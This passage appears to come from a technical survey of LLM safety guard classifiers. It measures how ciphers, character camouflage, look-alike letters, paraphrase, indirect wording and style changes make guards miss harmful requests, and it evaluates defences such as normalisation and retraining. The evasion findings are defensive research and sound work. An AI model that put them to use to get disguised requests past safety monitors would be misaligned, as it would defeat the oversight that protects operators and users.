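Nearly all the guards failed on ciphers. Twelve of the 15 missed every unsafe prompt in at least one of the three codes. The other three are also less impressive than they look. Granite Guardian 3 2B, for example, flagged every prompt in Morse code and Unicode numbers, whether harmful or harmless. Across all 45 combinations of model and cipher, the share of harmful prompts caught never exceeded the share of harmless prompts flagged by more than 28 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged harmless prompts in Unicode numbers more often than harmful ones (48% against 29%).

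The other half of the study tested published attacks designed to manipulate language models, and most of the guards were vulnerable to those too.

### The average and the worst of several

The 32% miss rate under the worst camouflage is higher than the rate for any single type. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 22% of unsafe prompts without vowels, 13% with reversed syllables, 10% in leetspeak, 4% with full stops, 3% with spaces and 2% with split words. The average across these six types is 9%.

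As with the jailbreak templates, the worst case is higher because it counts a prompt as missed if at least one of its versions gets through. Let $m_i$ be the miss rate for alteration $i$ out of $k$. If failures under different alterations were independent, the share of prompts with at least one miss would be

$$W = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1 - m_i)$$

For the six camouflages this gives

$$1 - 0.78 \times 0.87 \times 0.90 \times 0.96 \times 0.97 \times 0.98 \approx 0.44$$

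The observed 32% is well below 44%, so a prompt that gets through in one disguise is more likely than others to get through in another. One plausible reason is that the guard scored the original versions of some prompts only just above the threshold, so almost any change pushes them below it.

Without any assumption about independence, the worst case still has limits:

$$\max_i m_i \;\le\; W \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i m_i\Big)$$

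The share of prompts that fail under at least one camouflage would be 22% if all of them also failed without their vowels, and 54% if no prompt failed under more than one camouflage. The typos show the same pattern. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rates for the five kinds of typo average 9.4%. If the misses were independent, it would miss 39% of prompts under at least one kind, but it misses 20%.

A tester therefore cannot calculate the worst case from the separate miss rates alone, and needs the verdict for each version of each prompt. The average is usually more relevant for accidental errors, because a customer who mistypes a question does not try five kinds of typo to get past the guard. An adaptive adversary might, but a guard that performed as Llama Guard did here would catch most of those attempts, giving an operator who logs blocked messages a chance to notice them.

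### High recall from flagging everything unusual

The four Granite Guardian models catch nearly all camouflaged unsafe prompts, but they do so by flagging camouflaged text whether or not it is harmful. Even with the worst of the six types of camouflage for each prompt, none of the models missed more than 7% of the unsafe prompts. In leetspeak (the "look-alike characters" in the earlier table of controls), each model also flagged between 92% and 99% of the safe control prompts.

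The table below compares Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, one of the four, with Llama Guard 3 8B on all six camouflages, using Bassani and Sanchez's results. As before, the difference is recall minus the false positive rate. For Granite Guardian on leetspeak, the difference is 1.00 − 0.92 = 0.08.

| Camouflage | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: recall | False positive rate | Difference | Llama Guard 3 8B: recall | False positive rate | Difference |
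|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels removed | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Full stops inserted | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words split | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Syllables reversed | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Leetspeak | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Granite Guardian catches nearly every harmful prompt with inserted spaces or split words, and it rarely flags harmless prompts altered in the same way. Its false alarms come mainly from changes that make a word look strange. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite models have learned to treat camouflaged keywords as unsafe, whatever the prompt is about. Differences of one or two points mean little with 100 prompts of each kind.

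Detectors of AI-written text can fail in the same way. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) inserted invisible, zero-width characters into both human-written and machine-written documents. One detector's AUC appeared to rise from 0.75 to almost 1 when they compared altered machine text with unaltered human text. When they altered both, the AUC fell to 0.58, and the detector flagged 98% of the human documents as machine-written.

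### Measurements on newer guards

Bassani and Sanchez tested guards that were available by early 2025. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), by Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin of the Russian company HiveTraceLab, broadly compares more recent guards. The researchers took 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian and applied eight transformations, including random capitals, inserted symbols, transliteration into Latin letters and one informal rewording. The table shows seven of the 15 guards in their main comparison.

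| Guard | Harmful missed: unaltered | Harmful missed: altered | Harmless flagged: unaltered | Harmless flagged: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Shieldstral | 13% | 24% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
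| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Newer guards are still sensitive to altered text. Of the 15 tested, all but the three Llama Guard models missed more harmful requests after alteration, and the miss rate roughly doubled for several of the strongest. Llama Guard 4 missed far fewer harmful requests once they were altered, but its false alarms also rose sharply. The alterations seem to have pushed its verdicts towards "unsafe" for both harmful and harmless text.

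The false alarm columns overstate the change because they compare different messages. The unaltered harmless set contains 4,234 requests, but only 450 of them were seeds for the altered versions. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the guard that Oblakov and colleagues built, flagged 1.6% of the full set but 5.3% of those 450. Its 13% false alarm rate on the altered requests should therefore be compared with about 5% rather than 2%. The miss rates don't have this problem, since the altered harmful requests come from the same 345 seeds. HiveTraceLab wrote the test set and used it while developing its own guard, which may favour that guard over the others.

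Some of these transformations happen by accident. Russian speakers often switch between two keyboard layouts, and forgetting to switch produces Latin letters in place of Russian words. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 26% of harmless requests typed this way and missed 12.5% of harmful ones. Writing in capitals raised its false positive rate to 17%. The company repeatedly tried to fix such errors by training on altered text, but this reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

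Larger models don't always handle altered text better. On a subset of the test, Oblakov and colleagues compared their 0.6-billion-parameter guard with a 32-billion-parameter model that they had considered using as its teacher. The large model wrongly flagged 83% of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, while the small guard wrongly flagged 25%.

### Normalising the text

Many alterations change characters without changing what a reader sees, so an application can reverse them before the text reaches the guard. Unicode normalisation reverses some of them by replacing variants of a character with one plain form. For example, it turns the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones. It does not merge letters from different alphabets, so it does not change the Cyrillic letter in the altered "freeze" to a Latin e.

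Look-alikes from other alphabets therefore need a separate table that maps each one to the letter it resembles. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written text, applies such a table first. It then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents and invisible formatting characters, and reduces repeated spaces to one. The procedure takes negligible time. Normalising the text to be classified helped, but normalising the training data as well removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

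Shill and Nandi measured how much detection a similar procedure restores. After it removed invisible characters, 97% of the affected documents were identical to the originals, and all nine detectors performed as they had on unaltered text. The procedure also undid most of the damage from look-alike characters, for which they compared a table of 47 pairs with the Unicode Consortium's full list.

| | Small table | Full Unicode list |
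|---|---|---|
| Mappings to basic Latin characters | 47 | 1,861 |
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection after cleaning, relative to unaltered text | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Unaltered documents rewritten | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list removed more look-alikes than the small table but restored detection no better, and it damaged ordinary text. It maps several characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital I can become a lower-case l. But the small table had an advantage in this test, because Shill and Nandi designed it around the substitutions that the test's attack program makes. An adversary could choose look-alikes outside its 47 pairs.

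Both tables assume that the text should be in Latin letters. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would garble ordinary Russian, so a bank with Russian-speaking customers might restrict the replacement to words that mix the two alphabets. Removing accents also changes meaning in some languages, as when the German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already). An operator can reduce these risks by giving the cleaned text only to the guard and passing the original to the protected model, but the guard might still misjudge the garbled text.

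Evidence from safety classifiers is scarcer. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes one for Polish, with an added step that reverses common disguises before classification. With this step, about two-thirds fewer predictions changed when the text was altered, and macro F1 on altered text rose by 6.9 points. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and averages the result over the classifier's five categories. The training data already included typos, leetspeak and look-alike characters, so cleaning the text can apparently help even a classifier trained on such alterations.

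In Shill and Nandi's tests, normalisation did nothing against replaced words, because a synonym is an ordinary string of characters. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning the input may relieve some of the problems they found with typos, though they did not test this. A spelling corrector would have to guess what the writer meant, and it could easily change an unusual surname or product name.

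### Changing the tokeniser

Another approach makes the tokeniser less sensitive to small changes instead of altering the text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a modified tokeniser that resists inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper on the toolkit that includes this guard, calls it "hardened tokenization" and gives the same purpose.

Neither document reports a measurement of the modification's effect. The second version of Prompt Guard caught far more attacks than the first at the same false positive rate, but Meta had also expanded the training data and changed the training objective. Meta attributes the improvement to the new objective. To isolate the tokeniser's contribution, it would have to test two models that differ only in their tokenisers on altered text. Meta also warns that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to get past the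 guard.

*Pixel-KWS* takes the idea further by replacing tokens with a picture of the text, so that characters that look alike have similar representations inside the model. This suits look-alike characters well but would not obviously help with Morse code, which looks nothing like the original text. The system also detects spoken keywords rather than harmful requests.

An unmodified tokeniser can also help flag disguised text. *Broken-Token* proposes dividing the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens, because disguised text breaks into many short tokens. In the toy example, "freeze" has six characters per token and the version with the Cyrillic letter has 1.5. The check takes almost no extra computation, since the application has to tokenise the text anyway.

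A low ratio shows only that a message is unusual. Harmless messages containing order numbers, web addresses or program code may also break into short tokens, as may harmless text in languages that were rare in the tokeniser's training data. Blocking every message with a low ratio would repeat Granite Guardian's mistake with leetspeak. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which covers guards for agents, pairs disguised harmful requests with innocent ones that look similar. The innocent ones include a question about why a space appears as %20 in web addresses, a request to practise Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, and a query about an order whose number mixes letters and digits. A low ratio is therefore a better reason to send a message to a slower check than to refuse it.

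### Decoding before classification

An application can try to decode an encoded message and give the guard the result. How much this helps depends on which codes the decoder covers. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner handled look-alike characters, invisible characters and wide Latin letters without extra help. The scanner missed instructions written in Base64, a common way of writing data with 64 ordinary characters, or in the percent codes of web addresses. Both would need to be decoded first. The researchers did not test messages with several layers of encoding.

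Decoding one layer of encoding can reveal another. *CASHEWS* (2026), a tool that prepares software packages for a language model to check for malicious code, therefore works in a loop. In each round, it decodes whatever patterns it can and inserts the results into the code. It stops when it can decode nothing more or reaches a fixed limit. A guard also needs a limit, because otherwise someone could tie up the application with a message encoded hundreds of times.

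Decoders can also treat ordinary text as encoded. The word "card", for example, is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. If the application replaced the word with those bytes, the guard would lose part of an ordinary question. It is safer to keep the original and check both versions.

Checking several versions of a message can block more harmless messages. Suppose a guard flags 1% of harmless texts. If the application checks the original and three decoded versions, and blocks the message when any of the four is flagged, it could block up to 4% of harmless messages. The increase affects only messages that the decoder changes, but the guard may well make more mistakes on badly decoded text than on normal text.

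A language model could decode more codes than a fixed program, but it would be slower and might restore the text incorrectly. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) had models restore obscured program code before working on it, which lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Two strong models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved about 90% of the tasks without restoring the code first. For models of moderate ability, the researchers suggest trying the obscured version first and restoring it only if that fails or another check flags it. The tasks involved programming rather than safety, but an operator could set up a guard the same way, running a lightweight check on every message and decoding only those that look encoded.

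### Checking the output

An output guard can avoid decoding. The protected model has to decode a Morse code message to answer it, and if it replies in plain English, the output guard has ordinary text to check. This works even for codes the developer never thought of.

The protection fails if the reply is also encoded. Even with plain replies, it depends on how well the output guard detects harmful content. Oblakov and colleagues tested the same 15 guards on 945 replies in ordinary Russian, 61 of them harmful. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 26% of the harmful replies and Llama Guard 4 missed 69%. The guards received each reply without the request that led to it, which probably made the task harder.

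Output guards can also block too much. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged only 4% of the safe replies in that test. On another set, in which every reply responded to an attempted attack, it flagged 40 of 71 safe replies, including 22 of 40 refusals. Flagging a refusal does little damage if the user receives a standard refusal instead. But the other 18 flagged replies were harmless answers in which the model played along with a role-play, and users of a real application would not have received them.

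## Paraphrase

A guard's verdict can also change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Pinneri and Louizos describe a guard that scores answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, an application would show the user the first refusal and block the second, although both are harmless.

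The word "unsafe" is the likely cause. A guard learns which words tend to occur with which label, and words about danger are probably more common in harmful training examples than in harmless ones. Similarly, if every request for verse in the bank's training data contained "poem", its guard might block "Write a poem about my dog" but let through "Put my dog into verse". It might also block a customer who asks about the poem in the bank's own advert. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described the BERT encoder's reliance on superficial cue words. This kind of mistake can also let harmful text through, since guards can treat refusal wording in a harmful answer as a sign of safety, according to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026).

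### Counting changed verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often paraphrases change a guard's verdict. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for research on hate speech. They used the language model Qwen 1.5 4B to answer the prompts, paraphrase the answers and discard paraphrases that it classified as different in meaning. Six guards then scored the results: a small and a large version of each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma.

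The study paraphrases only answers, so it provides little evidence about how guards handle reworded requests. The guards also had access to the user's prompt but were instructed to judge only the answer.

The main measure is the label flip rate, the share of seed items for which at least one paraphrase changes the classifier's label. For $N$ original answers, where answer $j$ has the paraphrases $a_{j1}, a_{j2}, \dots$ and $\ell$ is the guard's label at a threshold of 0.5,

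$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\{\, j : \ell(a_{ji}) \neq \ell(a_{j0}) \text{ for at least one } i \,\}\Big|$$

Here $a_{j0}$ is the original answer. Like other worst-case measures, the rate can rise but not fall as paraphrases are added. It also doesn't show which of the two verdicts was correct.

Pinneri and Louizos calculate the label flip rate separately for three bins, based on the original answer's score: confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 to 1). An answer that scores 0.48 crosses the threshold with a slight change in score, while one that scores below 0.25 needs a large change. The table gives these rates before any retraining.

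| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Between 36% and 75% of the answers that a guard first scored as confidently unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Under 1% of the confidently safe answers flipped in the other direction.

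### How far the numbers can be trusted

Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many answers are in each bin, but the percentages allow rough estimates. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flipped on 0.06% of the confidently safe answers, so that bin must have held more than 1,500 answers even if only one flipped. The confidently unsafe bins appear far smaller. The simplest fractions that match their percentages are 5 of 14 for Granite Guardian 2B, 7 of 18 for ShieldGemma 9B and 17 of 32 for ShieldGemma 2B. Multiples such as 10 of 28 would also fit, and the round percentages of the other three guards match too many fractions to indicate the bin size. Still, the flip rates for confidently unsafe answers, the most alarming column in the table, were probably calculated from a few dozen answers per guard or fewer.

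If the simplest fractions are right, the Wilson interval is 16% to 61% for Granite Guardian 2B and 36% to 69% for ShieldGemma 2B. These intervals overlap too much to rank the guards by this column. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the unsafe and safe bins, since even 16% is far above 1%.

Invalid paraphrases, rather than errors by the guards, might explain part of this lopsided pattern. By the optimistic estimate given earlier for Qwen 1.5 4B as a judge, about 96% of the paraphrases it accepts keep the meaning. If each answer had ten paraphrases and errors were independent, $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%, of the sets would contain at least one invalid paraphrase, and one can be enough for a set to count as a flip. A failed paraphrase of a hateful answer may be milder than the original, or even a refusal, and a guard that labels it safe is right. A failed paraphrase of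 a harmless answer usually stays harmless, so the correct label doesn't change.

Tone can also affect the score. Llama Guard 3 8B gave 0.50 to a bureaucratic sentence saying that people must return to their "respective national jurisdictions", and 0.02 to a paraphrase telling them to go back to their own country. The paraphrase is a familiar taunt, so a lower score is defensible.

The refusals that people wrote and checked are better evidence, because a refusal is harmless however it is worded. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of these refusals a high average score, between 0.96 and 0.999. But most of them scored over 0.9 lower than the standard refusal after at least one user prompt. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." averaged 0.98 but fell by 0.96 in its worst case. The guard was instructed to judge only the answer, but its score for the same sentence depended on the prompt before it.

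### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then used paraphrase sets to retrain the guards, without any human labels. The existing guard scores every paraphrase in a set, and a program combines the scores into one shared target $\hat{p}$. Training moves each paraphrase's score $p_i$ towards that target by minimising the average absolute difference, known as the L1 loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

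Only a small set of added weights changes, so the training fits on one graphics processor.

This loss does not use correct labels. A guard that scored every text at 0.99 would be useless, yet its loss and label flip rate would both be zero. Whether minimizing the loss produces a useful guard therefore depends on the choice of target.

A few high scores can pull the mean, the obvious choice of training target, over the threshold for "safe". Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases of an unsafe answer the scores 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95. It labels three of the five unsafe, but the mean is 0.52, so training would teach it to label all five safe. Over many such sets, the guard becomes consistent by labelling more unsafe answers safe.

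The method that Pinneri and Louizos propose, the skew-aware target, looks at the shape of the scores first. It converts each score to log-odds,

$$z_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where small differences would otherwise disappear. It then calculates Bowley's skewness from the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ of these values:

$$B = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

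A clearly positive $B$ means that a minority of paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, and the target becomes, for example, the 25th percentile. If a minority scored much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious. In the example, $B$ is about 0.85, so the target is the 25th percentile, a score of 0.30. Training would then pull all five scores towards 0.30, which teaches the guard to classify every version as unsafe.

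The method assumes that the guard classifies most of the paraphrases in a set correctly. If a guard wrongly rates four of five paraphrases as safe and correctly rates the fifth as unsafe, the target may well be high, and training will then remove the one correct verdict.

### What the training changed

The experiments confirmed the problem with averaging. Guards trained towards the mean often had the lowest flip rates, but some no longer scored any answer as confidently unsafe. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers with human safety labels, fell by about 1%. Training towards the median also reduced accuracy. The skew-aware target lowered flip rates less in the ambiguous bin but raised accuracy for five of the six guards.

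The next table gives the skew-aware results before and after training. Its third and fourth columns split all answers at the threshold of 0.5, so they include the ambiguous ones.

| Guard | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, all rated unsafe | Flips, all rated safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% → 22% | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% → 7% | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
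| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% → 0% | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% → 9% | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% → 5% | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% → 3% | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, ratings flipped much less often for answers that had been confidently rated unsafe. But between 34% and 65% of all answers rated unsafe still flipped, and the flip rate for answers rated safe rose in five of the six guards.

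That rise could outweigh the improvement, because far more answers were rated safe. If ShieldGemma 2B rated 1,500 answers safe, the increase from 0.84% to 3.56% would mean about 40 additional flips. Before training, 63.6% of the answers it rated unsafe flipped, which would fit 28 of 44, so there may have been fewer than 40 flips to remove in that bin. Pinneri and Louizos report an overall reduction of about 58%, but that figure weights the three bins equally, regardless of how many answers each contains. The rates before and after training also cover partly different answers, because retraining a guard can move an answer from one bin to another.

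The training raised accuracy modestly, by 1.6 percentage points on average. The paper's figure of about 2.5% is relative to the starting accuracy. ShieldGemma became more consistent but still classifies these answers poorly, as its accuracy stays below 50% on a two-way decision. The training also improved calibration in four of the six guards, and its effect on styles absent from the training data was mixed.

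Newer guards may behave differently. On BeaverTails, *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 68 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 87 for Qwen3Guard 8B in its strict setting.

### Veiled requests

Most paraphrases replace a plain sentence with another plain sentence. Veiled wording leaves the reader to infer the writer's aim. A customer who tells the bank's assistant "It would be lovely to see my dog remembered in verse" wants a poem but has not asked for one. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, handwritten veiled prompts caused a large rise in missed requests.

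Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, automated such rewriting and checked strictly for changes of meaning. The study used indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. One version of each request is the original, and Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the others. Two language models had to agree that the versions had the same intent and differed clearly in bluntness. Of the 647 sets, 242 needed more than one attempt. Karne dropped 67 of the original 714 requests, including 29 that the rewriting model refused and 24 whose direct and blunt versions barely differed.

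Two people then checked 100 sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one, so only the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is reliable.

Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot messages. The table shows the share of the 647 harmful requests that each guard flagged.

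| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

All four guards caught fewer requests when the wording was indirect. The last row is less certain than the others, because gpt-oss-safeguard's verdict changed between runs for 17 to 25% of requests. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

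Most of the softer versions of harmful requests still asked for the harmful thing, rather than for something milder that a guard would be right to pass. Karne tested this with a protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, which answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. Two automatic graders compared these answers with the original requests and agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 86% of the 344. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of the 344 through, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the four guards, let 153 through.

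Protected models are also sensitive to smaller changes in wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of five paraphrases of requests that could serve good or bad purposes. In 25% of the sets, some answers were safe and others were not.

Karne's experiment on Qwen3Guard suggests that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added that difference to its activations while it processed other indirect requests. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100% with no change to the text, while a random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated from harmless messages alone raised the share to 96%. The experiment used one type of intervention on one guard, and harm and bluntness may overlap inside the model in ways this intervention can't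 separate.

Training on labelled rewrites greatly improved detection of indirect requests. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on indirect versions of the others that Gemma had answered. The original guard caught 24% of these. Training on the 450 requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three wordings raised it to 98%. But this last guard had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16% of harmless messages rewritten indirectly, up from 0.6%. When Karne added harmless messages in all three wordings to the training data, false alarms on indirect text fell to 1.1% and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

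Unlike Pinneri and Louizos's method, this one needs a label for every seed. The labels prevent the guard from becoming consistent by calling everything safe, and the harmless rewrites prevent it from calling every indirect request unsafe. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a collection of 2,000 harmless requests, each with five paraphrases, intended for finding requests that a model answers in one wording and refuses in another. This collection could also supply more harmless examples.

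### When the request is only context

Guards for agents seem much less sensitive to the wording of requests. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, reworded 58 user instructions in English in six ways, including typos, a terse style, a casual style and a human paraphrase. They left the agent's 1,220 proposed actions and the rest of the record unchanged, and compared the verdicts of 19 guards.

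Demirkiran and Ernstberger also included a placebo, which changed only the spaces in the instruction. The placebo changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a general model acting as a judge, about as many as the six rewordings, which changed 12.4 to 14.9%. After subtracting each guard's placebo rate, they found that rewording changed no more than 1.4% of any general-purpose model's verdicts. The largest effect was 3.5%, for ShieldAgent, a guard trained to judge agents. These figures are shares of all verdicts, so they are not comparable with label flip rates, which count a seed if any of its paraphrases changes the label.

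The results do not contradict Karne's, because these guards judge whether an action is safe and use the user's instruction only as background. The strongest of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts without the instruction. A guard that judges the request itself can rely only on the request's wording.

A test like Pinneri and Louizos's would also benefit from a placebo edit, such as adding an extra space. Some answers in the ambiguous bin may be so close to the threshold that even this edit would flip them, and those flips would be little evidence of how the guard handles meaning.

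### Rewording as a defence

Some defences generate paraphrases while the application is running. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite each request, scores the original and the rewrites for risk from 0 to 10 with four small models, and averages the scores. *SFCoT* (2026) applies a similar idea to the steps of a model's written reasoning. When a step's safety is unclear, it averages the scores of several paraphrases and intervenes if the scores vary too much.

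As described above, averaging can let a few reassuring scores hide several alarming ones. SFCoT's check on variation is a sensible precaution because it treats disagreement as a warning. Neither approach requires retraining the guard, but both add delay and cost. With three rewrites, SRD-GUARD's four scorers would make 16 assessments for every message. The rewriting model can also refuse or alter the meaning, as it can when researchers build a test set. Here, though, nobody reads the paraphrases before the application acts on them.

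Rewording does not always help an attacker. In a test of *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a defence with several layers, fewer harmful requests succeeded after automatic rewording than before.

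## Style, dialect and language

The paraphrases in the previous section mostly stayed in ordinary English, but people and models also write in other styles, dialects and languages. Style covers tone, formality and format. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language, with its own vocabulary and grammar. A change in any of the three often, but not always, leaves the correct label the same.

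| What changes | Example for the bank | When the correct label can change too |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "I hereby request that you freeze my card." | When the tone itself is the offence, as in an insult |
| Dialect | "My card how to freeze ah?" | When a phrase means something else in the dialect |
| Language | "Wie sperre ich meine Karte?" | When local law or custom differs |

Singlish speakers commonly talk of jumping onto the metro track to express frustration. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Localization* that people recognise the exaggeration but most guard classifiers flag it as self-harm. A test of such text needs labels from people who know the dialect or the country, because the label given to the standard English original may not fit the dialect version.

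### Styles absent from training

Pinneri and Louizos, who trained guards to score paraphrases consistently, also tested them on four styles that were not in the training data: Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate. The table gives the label flip rates before and after training, in the same three bins used earlier.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
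| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

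Before training, the new styles flipped between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe answers, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases.

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the benefits of training generalise to unseen styles. That holds for confidently unsafe answers, where the flip rate fell for all six guards and the average dropped from 48% to 23%. On ambiguous answers, the flip rate fell for five of the six guards. On confidently safe answers, it rose for three guards and fell for three. The average for safe answers fell from 18.2% to 16.4%, but only because Granite Guardian 2B improved so much. For the other five guards, the average rose from 12.0% to 13.6%.

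As with ordinary paraphrases, training could add more flips among safe answers than it removes among unsafe ones. Suppose Llama Guard 3 8B is confident about 1,000 answers and rates 990 safe and 10 unsafe. At the rates in the table, training would add about 35 flips among the safe answers and remove about two among the unsafe ones. An operator might still accept that trade if missing a harmful answer is much worse than blocking a harmless one. But an operator whose application uses pirate talk would have reason to test the guard on it first.

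The results for any single guard are uncertain. The simplest fractions that match Llama Guard 3 8B's rates on confidently unsafe answers are 7 of 12 before training and 10 of 27 after, and their Wilson intervals, 32% to 81% and 22% to 56%, overlap widely. Its rates on confidently safe answers imply at least 139 answers before training and 229 after, and with so few, chance could explain the increase. The fall in all six guards' rates on confidently unsafe answers is stronger evidence than any one guard's result.

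Some of the restyled answers also changed in meaning. One original answer recommended keeping people with mental disabilities apart from society, and the Shakespearean version turned the recommendation into a question. Llama Guard 3 8B scored the original 0.26 and the question 0.94. In another case, it scored a statement that the Mexican flag should not fly in the United States 0.21 and a pirate version 0.85. After training, the two scores were closer, at 0.56 and 0.44, but still on opposite sides of the threshold.

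### The style of the answering model

If the bank replaces its protected model, the answers that its output guard checks may change in length, format and tone, even though customers ask the same questions.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks, mainly to study their confidence scores. One experiment grouped answers to jailbreak attempts by which of ten models wrote them. The table gives each guard's lowest and highest F1 score across those models.

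| Guard | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.0 (OpenChat) | 88.9 (Qwen) | 18.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) | 31.2 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) | 58.1 |
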